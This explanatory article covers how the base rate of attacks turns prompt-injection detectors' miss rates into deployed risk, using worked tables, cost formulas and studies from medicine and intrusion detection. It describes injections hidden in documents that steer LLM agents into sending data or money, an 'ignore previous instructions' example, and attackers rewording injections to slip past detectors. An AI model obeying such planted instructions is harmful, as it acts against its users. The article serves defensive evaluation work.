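# Intrinsic detector performance and deployed risk: how the rate of attacks enters the evaluation of detectors

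## Detectors, their error rates and the rate of attacks

An attack detector is software that scores how likely each incoming item is to be an attack and flags the item if the score is high enough. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. The number of attacks it misses in a day depends on both the miss rate and the number of attacks that arrive, which is a property of the operator's traffic rather than the software. Evaluations usually report the miss rate, but the people who run a detector have to deal with the daily number of missed attacks. People in medicine and computer security have argued about this gap for decades. The same problem now arises with the detectors that developers place in front of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

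### Prompt injection and the detector in front of the model

Applications built on an LLM routinely feed it text from outside sources, such as web pages, emails, retrieved documents and the output of other software. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model carries it out instead of the user's task or in addition to it. In the indirect form, the attacker never writes to the model, which reads the instruction in a document or a tool's output. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents, which are LLMs that act by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. A successful injection can make an agent send out data or money on the attacker's behalf.

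A detector reads the text and returns a score between 0 and 1. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the string "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a string that opens with an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The detector flags text that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator, and the application blocks the flagged text or sends it to a person for review. Otherwise, the text passes and the model acts on it. Scores don't separate attacks from harmless text as cleanly in real documents as in Meta's two examples, so the detector's errors depend heavily on the threshold.

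### The two-by-two table

Every input is either an attack or benign, and the detector either flags it or passes it. This gives four possible outcomes, and every error rate in this field is a ratio between counts of these outcomes.

A hypothetical assistant reads 100,000 documents a day, of which 1 in 1,000 carries an injection. Its detector misses 69.3% of the attacks and flags 14.5% of the benign documents. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured those rates for Prompt-Guard-2 86M, a freely available detector from Meta, on one class of indirect injections. The daily volume is an assumption, and so is the attack rate of 1 in 1,000, a round number chosen for the calculation. Nobody has a good figure for the attack rate in real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues say only that successful hijacks are likely to be a small and unknown share of the sessions a security team audits.

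*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains that four quantities are enough to fill the whole table: the number of inputs N, the share of attacks π, and the detector's error rates on attacks and on benign inputs.

- Missed attacks: N × π × 0.693 = 100 × 0.693, about 69.
- Caught attacks: the other 31.
- Benign documents flagged: N × (1 − π) × 0.145 = 99,900 × 0.145, about 14,486.
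- Benign documents passed: the remaining 85,414.

| | Attack | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 14,486 | 14,517 |
| Passed | 69 | 85,414 | 85,483 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The definitions follow from the cells.

| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence, π) | attacks ÷ all inputs | 0.001 |
| False-negative rate (FNR, miss rate) | missed attacks ÷ all attacks | 0.693 |
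| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged benign inputs ÷ all benign inputs | 0.145 |
| Precision | caught attacks ÷ all flagged inputs | 0.002 |
| False omission rate | missed attacks ÷ all passed inputs | 0.0008 |
| Deployed risk | missed attacks ÷ all inputs | 0.0007 |

Other fields use different names for the same ratios. Recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate all mean one minus the FNR, and specificity is one minus the FPR. Doctors call precision the positive predictive value, and one minus the false omission rate the negative predictive value. In the table, every input gets a verdict, but a detector that is itself an LLM does not always give one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injection detection on web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its rates except where it explicitly counts refusals as flags. Operators cannot exclude them, because they have to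 either block each of those pages or let it through.

In the example, a reviewer of the day's flags opens about 470 documents for each real attack. Only about one in 1,230 of the passed documents is an attack, but this is mostly because attacks are rare. With no detector at all, the figure would be one in 1,000. Axelsson pointed this out in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. When nearly all events are benign, the chance that an unflagged event is harmless stays close to 1 almost regardless of how many intrusions the detector catches. A low false omission rate is therefore weak evidence of a good detector.

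### Two questions about a missed attack

The detector misses about 69 out of 100 attacks, a miss rate of 0.693. This rate depends only on the left-hand column of the table, which counts attacks, so removing half or all of the benign documents would not change it. A measure with this property is attack-conditional.

The deployed risk is the share of all documents that are missed attacks. It equals π × FNR, which here is 69 out of 100,000. This figure holds only for this stream of documents.

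The shares in such tables are easy to mix up. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the usual mistake in medical screening to what logicians call confusion of the inverse, such as inferring that an animal with four legs is probably a dog because a dog probably has four legs. In the example, the detector catches 31% of attacks, but only about 0.2% of the documents it flags are attacks. It misses the other 69% of attacks, but fewer than 0.1% of the documents it passes are attacks. Trevethan's four standard measures are all column shares or row shares. Deployed risk is neither, which may be part of why it seldom appears alongside them.

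The two kinds of share are useful to different people. Axelsson distinguishes the rates a tester obtains by running a detector on known intrusions from what the operator ultimately wants to know, which is whether an alarm means there is an intrusion and whether the absence of an alarm means there is none. Shiu and Gatsonis (2008), in *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, make much the same distinction for medicine. They write that measures conditional on true disease status suit technology assessment and health policy, while measures conditional on the test result suit doctors and patients making decisions. Most evaluations nonetheless focus on the measures conditional on disease status, partly, according to Shiu and Gatsonis, because these do not in theory change with prevalence, so results from different populations remain comparable.

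Multiplying π by the FNR is valid only if both use the same unit and the same definition of an attack. Biswas calculates the miss rate over documents that contain an injected instruction, whether or not the instruction works on any model. Abbasi and colleagues measure prevalence as the share of finished agent sessions that contain a successful hijack. Multiplying Biswas's miss rate by a base rate from an audit of hijacked sessions would therefore not give the share of documents or sessions that contain a missed attack.

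### The operating point

A detector's miss rate depends on its threshold. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer benign documents but miss more attacks, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The operating point is the threshold in use together with the two error rates it produces.

Researchers choose operating points in several ways. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, reports results at the default threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of benign inputs. It treats the 1% point as the one that matters, because a deployment that screens every tool output sees far more benign outputs than injected ones. It sets that threshold on the same benign inputs it tests on, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance. *PVDetector* (2026),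 which proposes a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets its threshold on 100 randomly chosen benign queries and tests on the rest, which is fairer. But a 1% ceiling on 100 queries allows only one false alarm, so the rate on new traffic could easily be a few times higher or lower.

The running example uses a threshold of 0.004, so the detector flags anything it scores as having at least a 0.4% chance of being an attack. Biswas chose this value because it flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts, then froze it and applied it to the documents unchanged. There it flags 14.5% of benign documents. Raising the threshold to 0.013 brings that false-positive rate back to 1% but increases the miss rate to 96.0%. In the daily table, the detector would then miss 96 attacks, catch 4, and flag 999 benign documents. Compared with the frozen threshold, the operator would miss 27 more attacks and get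 about 13,500 fewer false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the error rates don't measure.

### Severity and harm per miss

Missed attacks can differ in how wrong their scores were. Biswas measures this with severity, S, the mean of one minus the attack score over the missed attacks. If the threshold is 0.5, a score just below it is a borderline error, while a score of 0.001 in effect rates the attack as safe. In the running example S is 0.998, so the missed attacks score about 0.002 on average.

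This result looks bad partly because of arithmetic. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, so S can never fall below one minus the threshold, which here is 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor and checks how far below the threshold the misses score. Their average score is lower than the threshold by a factor of two to thirty across his tests, and by a factor of about two in the running example. He argues that severity matters because an application relies more on a confident miss than on a less confident one. This is right for an application that uses the score itself, for instance to decide which passed documents to check again, but an application that only blocks or passes will treat scores of 0.003 and 0.0001 the same.

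Harm per miss is the loss that one undetected attack causes, and severity does not measure it. Two missed documents can both score 0.001 even though one makes the assistant answer in emoji and the other makes it forward a mailbox. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the label reflects only the intent to override instructions, regardless of how harmful the text might be or how likely the attack is to work, so a score trained on such labels is not a forecast of damage.

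Many missed attacks do no damage. When Biswas ran his injections against two small open models that had no other defence, about two in five worked. If that proportion held in the running example, fewer than 30 of the 69 missed attacks would have any effect. The instruction to substitute emoji worked every time on both models, making it the most reliable attack in the set, but on its own it is one of the least harmful. Biswas regards such overrides as a precondition for more damaging attacks, and he may well be right, but the loss then depends on what the attacker adds and what the application can do. To calculate an expected loss, an operator has to multiply π × FNR by the average harm per miss, and estimating that average requires knowledge of the application.

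### What "intrinsic" means

Chicco and colleagues call the true-positive and true-negative rates "classifier intrinsic" and treat prevalence as a property of the dataset. They add that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary, because it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers recruited. Biswas similarly uses "intrinsic" for severity, which he computes over attacks alone. The claim is narrow and algebraically correct. If the detector's scores on the attacks and the threshold are fixed, adding benign inputs cannot change the miss rate.

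A detector's miss rate depends on the attacks used to test it. At the same frozen threshold of 0.004, the detector in the running example misses 1.0% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. It misses 21.7% of scam and misinformation texts planted in documents, 53.2% of injections that arrive as stand-alone prompts, and 69.3% of planted instructions that change how the model responds without adding harmful content. Meta's model card reports that the same detector catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a private jailbreak benchmark, a miss rate of 2.5%. Meta's and Biswas's results do not contradict each other, because they used different attacks and different thresholds, but a buyer who saw only one of the two figures would have a poor idea of the other. The false-positive rate likewise depends on which benign inputs the tester chose.

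In medicine, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared how well examining tissue under a microscope detected the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients from Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists read both sets of samples and found the bacterium in 96.2% of the infected Portuguese patients and 66.3% of the infected Mozambicans. By the reference test, 98.1% of the Portuguese patients and 93.1% of the Mozambicans were infected, so a difference in prevalence can hardly account for the 30-point gap in sensitivity. Lunet and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria, which makes an infection easier to overlook.

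*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the problem to the definition of sensitivity as "the proportion of people with the disease who test positive", which does not specify which people. Shiu and Gatsonis similarly note that the theoretical invariance to prevalence depends on the assumption that only disease status affects the test result. For a prompt injection detector, the false negative rate should therefore be written as FNR(t, A), the probability that an attack drawn from the set A scores below the threshold t. This rate can safely be called "intrinsic" only in the sense that the base rate π is not one of its arguments.

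## How the base rate turns a miss rate into deployed risk

The formula for deployed risk, π × FNR, follows from one rule of probability. The chance that a document is an attack and that the detector misses it equals the chance that it is an attack, multiplied by the chance of a miss given an attack:

P(attack and missed) = P(attack) × P(missed | attack) = π × FNR

For the assistant in the running example, the deployed risk is 0.001 × 0.693, or about 69 missed attacks in its 100,000 daily documents. The false-positive rate does not affect this figure, so a detector that flags half of all benign documents has the same deployed risk as one that flags none, if both miss the same share of attacks.

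### Passed and flagged documents

Some of the documents that a detector passes are missed attacks, which make up a share π × FNR of the whole stream. The rest are benign, and they make up (1 − π)(1 − FPR). Dividing the missed attacks by everything that passed gives:

False omission rate = π·FNR / (π·FNR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR))

Precision has the same form but concerns the flagged documents. Writing TPR, the true-positive rate, for 1 − FNR:

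Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Axelsson derives equivalent formulas from Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm.

The two error rates do not depend on the base rate π. Deployed risk is proportional to π, so ten times as many attacks means ten times as many misses. The false omission rate and precision have π in both the numerator and the denominator, and neither is linear in it. The next table shows the example at three base rates with the same detector.

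| | π = 0.0001 | π = 0.001 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| False-negative rate | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| False-positive rate | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Missed attacks per day | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| Deployed risk | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| False omission rate | 0.00008 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| Precision | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The last two rows also look linear, but only because benign documents dominate both denominators. The curve becomes visible when attacks are more common or false alarms are rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection detectors, reports one detector's precision at a fixed operating point for several ratios of benign inputs to injections. Precision is 0.070 at 999 to 1 and 0.431 at 99 to 1, about six times higher for ten times the attack rate. At 90 to 10, another tenfold increase in the attack rate, precision only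 about doubles, to 0.893. The detector's deployed risk would have grown tenfold at each step.

Odds make the relation simpler. Dividing precision by one minus precision gives the odds that a flagged document is an attack:

Odds after a flag = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends on the traffic and the second on the detector. The three precision figures in *PIDS-Bench* each imply a second factor of about 75. For another detector in the benchmark, with precisions of 0.813, 0.284 and 0.038, it is about 39. For the detector in the running example it is 0.307 / 0.145, or 2.1, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that a document is an attack. Those odds are still very small after doubling, so the reviewer in the example opens hundreds of harmless documents for each real attack.

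If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions through has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When 0.1% are attacks, the defence has to let 99.9% of benign interactions through to reach 47.4%. If it still let only 99% through, its precision would be about 8%.

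The same work suggests running such checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases checked. This raises precision but may not reduce the application's overall deployed risk, because any attack that arrives elsewhere now goes unchecked. An operator who limits a detector in this way should count those attacks as misses.

### At least one miss

Some operators care less about the expected number of misses than about whether any attack gets through at all. The chance that a given document is not a missed attack is 1 − π·FNR. If the documents are independent of each other, the chance that none of n documents is a missed attack is that figure raised to the power n, so:

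P(at least one miss in n documents) = 1 − (1 − π·FNR)^n

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector in the running example leaves a 50% chance that at least one attack gets through in 10,000 documents. Without a detector, the chance would be 63%, so the reduction is fairly modest. The assistant reads 10,000 documents in under two and a half hours, and over a full day the chance with the detector rises to 99.9%.

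Even a much better detector would still miss attacks at this volume. Suppose it missed only 1% of them, about the rate at which the detector in the example misses jailbreaks. With 10 attacks a day, it would miss one every ten days on average and have a 95% chance of missing at least one in a month.

These figures assume that attacks are independent, and real attacks break that assumption in at least two ways. One is that an attacker may plant the same text in ten similar documents, which the detector will probably score alike, so that it catches all ten or misses all ten. If every attack came in such a batch, the expected number of misses in 10,000 documents would stay at 0.69, because expected values add even when events are dependent. The chance of any miss would drop from 50% to about 7%, but each failure would let ten attacks through together. Axelsson met a similar problem in computer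 logs. He estimated that an average intrusion affects ten records, so he treated ten records as one event.

The other is retrying, which increases the operator's risk because an attacker whose first injection fails can reword it and send it again. If each attempt had the same chance of being missed, independent of the others, the attacker would get through within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − FNR)^k. For the planted scams and misinformation that the example's detector misses 21.7% of the time, the attacker would get through within five attempts 71% of the time. But the attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again achieves nothing against a detector that always gives it the same score, while a rewording based on the last failure may do much better than the first try. Biswas built a program that rewrites injections as innocuous prose without access to a detector's internals,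 and it raised the detectors' miss rate to nearly one. Retrying also raises the base rate, since each attack that the detector catches may prompt another attempt.

For this reason, *BrowseSafe++* tests its adaptive attackers on 1,024 cases for each target and counts a case as a success if any attempt achieves the attacker's goal. It separately records success on the first attempt, before any revision. An operator who used the first-attempt rate in the formula above would understate the risk from attackers who retry.

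### How rare attacks flatter a detector

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.92% of the documents that the example's detector passes are benign, compared with 99.90% with no detector. Stopping 31 out of 100 attacks therefore raises this share by only 0.02 percentage points, and even a perfect detector would raise it by only 0.1 points over having no detector. Almost any vendor could truthfully claim that more than 99.9% of what its product passes is safe.

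Biswas also tested ProtectAI-v2, a detector from another vendor, on the same planted instructions. It misses 69.3% of them, the same share as the detector in the example, but it flags 39.7% of the benign documents. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.89% of what it passes is benign. Because it flags benign documents more often than attacks, a passed document is slightly more likely to be an attack than a document picked at random, so its false omission rate is worse than with no detector at all. Yet the two detectors have the same deployed risk, about 69 missed attacks a day. Their false omission rates differ only because they flag benign documents at different rates.

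Axelsson's 2000 argument is the classic statement of the problem in computer security. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records and has two attempted intrusions a day. With ten records per event, there are 100,000 events a day and the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, only about 66% of alarms would be genuine even if the software caught every intrusion. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, the figure would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to alarms at that rate.

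The detection rate has little influence on precision. Cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers precision by eight percentage points, while raising the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision by more than sixty. Axelsson concluded that the factor limiting such software is its ability to suppress false alarms. In the published test results of his day, he found several systems with false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, calling such probabilities "subjective at present", but his conclusion does not depend on the exact value. With ten times as many intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still leave at least five out of six alarms false.

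He wrote less about events that raise no alarm. The formula for the chance that such an event is harmless "raises no cause for concern", he wrote, and he called the effect "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". In his installation, that chance is about 0.99998 if the software catches nothing and about 0.999994 if it catches 70% of intrusions. Both numbers are close to 1, but the first means 2 missed intrusions a day and the second 0.6, or about 730 and 220 a year. The probability is reassuring about any single event, but the installation handles 100,000 events a day, so the useful number is the expected count of missed intrusions, which is π × FNR times the volume.

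The same problem arises in lawsuits, where software may sort millions of documents into those worth reviewing and those to set aside. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents among those set aside "elusion", which is the same quantity as the false omission rate. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that practitioners commonly present an elusion of about 1% as proof of a good search. They give the example of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a review that labels every document irrelevant. The review finds no relevant documents, yet its elusion is 1% and its accuracy is 99%. They add that elusion becomes useful when multiplied by the size of the discarded set, because the product estimates how many relevant documents the search missed. Similarly, multiplying a detector's false omission rate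 by the share of documents it passes gives π × FNR again.

The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in a United States federal court in which this multiplication mattered. A party had sampled almost 2,400 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. At that rate, the whole discarded set of about 660,000 would still contain some 530 relevant documents. The special master, whom the court had appointed to handle the exchange of documents, objected that the rate might mislead because the discarded set held too many irrelevant documents. Adding irrelevant documents to the set lowers elusion even if no more relevant ones are found.

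By coincidence, 0.08% is also the false omission rate in the running example, and an operator who tried to check it by sampling would learn little. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of 1,600 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, then with 95% confidence at most 0.23% of the discarded set is relevant. For the assistant, 0.23% of a day's passed documents is nearly 200, but only 100 attacks arrive each day, so a clean sample of that size could not distinguish the detector from no detector. Pooled calibration error is similarly diluted because it averages over attacks and benign inputs together.

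### Comparing detectors at a shared base rate

If two detectors face the same stream and the same type of attack, they can be ranked by deployed risk without knowing the base rate π. Both miss rates are multiplied by the same π, so the detector that misses the smaller share of attacks has the lower deployed risk at any base rate above zero.

Meta also publishes a smaller version of the example's detector, with 22 million parameters instead of 86 million. On planted scams and misinformation, Biswas measured a miss rate of 0.217 for the larger model and 0.900 for the smaller. If 1 document in 1,000 carried such an attack, the assistant would miss 22 attacks a day with the larger model and 90 with the smaller. At 1 in 10,000, it would miss about 2 with the larger and 9 with the smaller. At any base rate, the smaller model misses about four times as many. The detector with the higher ratio of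 TPR to FPR also has the higher precision at any base rate, because the odds formula multiplies both detectors' ratios by the same factor, which depends only on π.

So a tester who only wants to know which detector misses fewer attacks of one type can leave π out, which is a good reason to publish miss rates by themselves. This assumes that miss rates do not shift with the base rate and that attackers do not adapt to the detector they face. A buyer still needs π, because the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 68 missed attacks a day to 7 as attacks become rarer, and a gap of 7 may not justify the cost of running the larger detector. The base rate can also change which detector ranks first once a buyer combines missed attacks and false alarms into a single measure of loss.

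### The attack mix

Attacks on a real application are of several types, and a detector may handle one type well and another badly. Let w_k be the share of type k among all attacks, so that the shares add up to 1, and let FNR_k be the miss rate on that type. The overall miss rate is then the weighted average:

FNR = Σ w_k·FNR_k

The weights are the attack mix, and they can change the order of two detectors even though a shared π cannot. On jailbreaks, Biswas measured a miss rate of 0.136 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.083 for the smaller Meta model. On planted instructions that change how the model responds, which he calls hijacks, the rates are 0.693 and 0.967. If an application faces only these two types and a share J of the attacks are jailbreaks, the overall rates are:

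- ProtectAI-v2: 0.136·J + 0.693·(1 − J)
- The smaller Meta model: 0.083·J + 0.967·(1 − J)

ProtectAI-v2 and the Meta model miss equally many attacks overall when 0.053·J = 0.274·(1 − J), which gives a share J of about 0.84. ProtectAI-v2 misses fewer below that share, and the Meta model misses fewer above it.

| Jailbreaks among attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Smaller Meta model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.415 | 0.525 |
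| 73% | 0.289 | 0.326 |
| 84% | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.192 | 0.171 |

The 73% row uses the mix in Biswas's own data, which contain 396 jailbreaks and 150 hijacks. He reports each type separately, but a tester who pooled them would conclude that ProtectAI-v2 misses fewer attacks than the Meta model. If the tester had collected 800 jailbreaks of the same kind instead of 396, the Meta model would have missed fewer, even though the detectors and the benign inputs were the same.

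The crossing point is less certain than two decimal places suggest. The 95% confidence intervals for the jailbreak miss rates, 0.104 to 0.169 and 0.058 to 0.114, overlap slightly. If the true rates were closer together, the crossing would move towards 100%, and if they were equal, there would be no crossing.

The thresholds also complicate the comparison, because Biswas froze them before these tests. On each type of attack, the detector with fewer misses raises many more false alarms. In the jailbreak test, ProtectAI-v2 flags 1.3% of the benign prompts and the Meta model flags 19.6%. In the hijack test, ProtectAI-v2 flags 39.7% of the benign documents and the Meta model flags 2.7%. The area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold, ranks the detectors in the opposite order from their miss rates in both tests. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign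 input. On jailbreaks it is 0.986 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.955 for the Meta model, and on hijacks it is 0.424 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.585 for the Meta model. The flip therefore holds for anyone who runs these detectors at these thresholds, but it is poor evidence about which detector is better.

The ranking of two detectors cannot flip in this way if one has a lower miss rate on every type of attack and both face the same mix. The larger Meta model, for example, has a lower miss rate than the smaller one on all four types of attack that Biswas tested. But published figures often come from different test sets, and the worse detector can then look better. The smaller model would miss 17% of attacks in a test set of 90% jailbreaks and 10% hijacks, while the larger would miss 35% in a set with equal numbers of each, so a buyer who saw only those two figures would choose the worse model.

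Antivirus testing shows how much the mix can matter with real attack data. In *Does Prevalence Matter?* (2015), Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues rescored the results of a March 2015 file-detection test by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation. The ordinary score counts every malicious file equally, but the new one gave more weight to files and malware families that more computers had encountered, according to reports from Microsoft's customers. Of 17 vendors, five moved three or more places in the ranking. The three that fell had missed more files from widespread families than their neighbours, and the two that rose had mostly missed files from rare ones. The worst product's miss rate dropped from 13.7% to 1.2%.

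The shift was possible because malware is unevenly spread. According to the slides of the talk (Virus Bulletin, 2015), 15 of 4,891 families accounted for 48% of encounters that month, while the 3,972 rarest accounted for 6%. The mix also differs by country. When Stewart and colleagues recalculated the scores for each country, some of the top five vendors did very well in certain countries and less well in others, such as Brazil, China and Korea.

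The new ranking warrants caution. Two of the five people who wrote the paper worked for Microsoft, which sells antivirus software, and the other three for AV-Comparatives. They acknowledge that weights taken from one vendor's customers can skew the results. They also tried several weighting schemes and found that the simplest, which weights each file by how many computers encountered it, underrates malware families whose files change with every victim. Most vendors moved little, and the top two kept their places. Still, the comparison shows that weights alone can reorder products, because both rankings used the same detection results. The same is true of AV-Comparatives' *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Tests*, which re-scored tests from 2013 and 2014 without running new ones.

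Benign inputs also come in types, so the false-positive rate is a weighted average too. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that, at one threshold, flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign agent sessions, 21.8% of sessions in which an attack failed, and 38.7% of what they call hard negatives. They conclude that a precision figure means little unless the tester states which harmless sessions went into it.

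Axelsson recognised the limits of a single detection rate in his own model. Some intrusions are easier to detect than others, he noted, so a fuller treatment would replace the yes-or-no question with a separate one for each type of intrusion. For deployed risk, that means giving each type its own base rate. If π_k is the share of all inputs that are attacks of type k, then:

Deployed risk = Σ π_k·FNR_k

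The weights in the pooled miss rate are these same base rates divided by their total, w_k = π_k / π. Adding benign inputs to a test does not change the weights, so the pooled miss rate is still an attack-conditional measure, but adding more jailbreaks changes the weights and therefore the pooled rate. A miss rate pooled over attack types thus already depends on base rates set by whoever assembled the test. An operator who faces attack types in other proportions cannot correct for this unless the tester also publishes the miss rate for each type.

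## Measures that include the base rate and costs, and standards that leave them out

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attack. Decision theory handles this by putting a cost on each kind of error. If C_miss is the average loss from a missed attack and C_fa is the average loss from a false alarm, such as a reviewer's time or a delayed email, then:

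Expected cost per input = π·FNR·C_miss + (1 − π)·FPR·C_fa

The first term is the deployed risk, π × FNR, multiplied by the harm per miss. The second term adds the cost of false alarms, which deployed risk does not include. This version of the formula assigns zero cost to correct decisions.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a detector gives a document the score x. The likelihood ratio, L(x), is how common that score is among attacks divided by how common it is among benign documents. The odds formula for flagged documents also holds for a single score, with L(x) in place of TPR / FPR:

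P(attack | x) / P(benign | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × L(x)

Passing the document has an expected cost of C_miss × P(attack | x), and flagging it has an expected cost of C_fa × P(benign | x). Flagging is at least as cheap when the odds of an attack are no lower than C_fa / C_miss. Substituting the expression for the odds and rearranging gives the rule:

Flag when L(x) ≥ (1 − π)·C_fa / (π·C_miss)

The total cost of the stream is the sum of the costs of its documents, so choosing the lower-cost action for each document minimises the total.

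The rule includes the base rate π, so an operator who follows the rule will move the threshold when attacks become rarer or more common. The next table shows the effect for an invented detector. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign documents and 2 for attacks. A missed attack is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stream has 100,000 documents.

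| | π = 0.01 | π = 0.001 | π = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag when L is at least | 0.99 | 9.99 | 99.99 |
| False-negative rate | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| Missed attacks | 157 | 56 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 15,800 | about 1,570 | 48 |

The detector gives each document the same score in all three columns, yet its miss rate rises from 16% to 90%. Attacks become a hundred times rarer from left to right, but missed attacks fall only about seventeenfold because the operator lets a larger share through to avoid false alarms. The miss rate is independent of the base rate only if the threshold is fixed. A tester who publishes one miss rate has picked one threshold, which suits some combinations of base rate and cost but wastes money at others.

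The rule also needs a likelihood ratio, but most injection detectors return a score between 0 and 1. An operator can convert the score to a likelihood ratio by comparing scores on known attacks and known benign documents. The conversion will be wrong if future attacks differ from the known ones.

### A break-even base rate

Deployed risk ranks two detectors the same way at every base rate, but expected cost may not. On planted scams and misinformation, the larger of Meta's two detectors misses 21.7% of attacks and flags 14.5% of benign documents, according to Biswas. The smaller one misses 90.0% and flags 2.7%. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the two cost the same when:

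π × (0.900 − 0.217) × 100 = (1 − π) × (0.145 − 0.027)

This gives a base rate of about 0.17%, or 1 document in 580. The smaller model has the lower cost below that rate, and the larger one does above it. The table gives each model's cost for 100,000 documents, measured in false alarms, along with the cost of running no detector.

| | π = 0.1% | π = 0.2% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 16,656 | 18,811 | 36,055 |
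| Smaller model | 11,697 | 20,695 | 92,673 |
| No detector | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the smaller model costs less than the larger one, but running neither costs even less. The larger model becomes worth running at about 0.185%. The smaller one becomes worth running only at about 0.27%, and by then the larger model costs less. So at these thresholds and this cost ratio the smaller model is never the best choice, which a buyer who compared only the two detectors would miss. Above a base rate of about 3.8%, blocking every document would cost less than running the larger model.

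These figures depend on the assumed cost ratio at least as much as on the detectors. The break-even rate falls to 0.017% if a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms and rises to 1.7% if it costs as much as 10. The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. If an attack that works costs as much as 100 false alarms, but only two in five attacks work, the average missed attack costs as much as 40 and the break-even rate is 0.43%.

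The measured rates are also uncertain because Biswas had only 60 attacks of this type. The break-even example is therefore better evidence that the ranking can change than of the base rate at which it changes. His 95% confidence intervals run from 0.117 to 0.333 for the larger model's miss rate and from 0.817 to 0.967 for the smaller one's. The extremes of these intervals put the break-even rate anywhere from 0.14% to 0.24%. The smaller model caught six of the 60 attacks, and if it had caught nine, it would have been the lowest-cost option over a narrow range of base rates.

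### Intrusion detection

Researchers on intrusion detection worked through the same problem two decades ago. In 2001 Gaffney and Ulvila proposed an expected cost that allows for an operator who ignores the detector. With R for C_miss / C_fa, their formula is:

Expected cost = min[π·FNR·R, (1 − π)(1 − FPR)] + min[π·(1 − FNR)·R, (1 − π)·FPR]

The first bracket covers events that raise no alarm, and the second covers events that do. In each case the operator either ignores the events and bears the cost of the attacks among them, or responds and bears the cost of responding to the harmless ones, whichever cost is lower. At a base rate of 0.1%, both of Meta's detectors have a cost of 10,000 per 100,000 documents, exactly the same as having no detector, because the operator's lowest-cost policy is to ignore their alarms. Gaffney and Ulvila argued that a detector's value depends on its error rates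 and also on the hostility of its environment and the costs of error, both of which the operator has to supply.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, took up the question in 2006 with the example of a company choosing between two products. One detects a tenth more attacks but raises a hundred times as many false alarms. The two error rates alone cannot settle which to buy. Their expected cost has a separate price for each of the four outcomes, so catching an intrusion can count as a profit:

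Expected cost = p·[C(1,0)·(1 − P_D) + C(1,1)·P_D] + (1 − p)·[C(0,0)·(1 − P_FA) + C(0,1)·P_FA]

Here p is the base rate, P_D is the detection rate and P_FA is the false-alarm rate. The first number in each C is 1 if there is an intrusion, and the second is 1 if there is an alarm. With zero costs for correct decisions, the formula reduces to the one at the start of this section.

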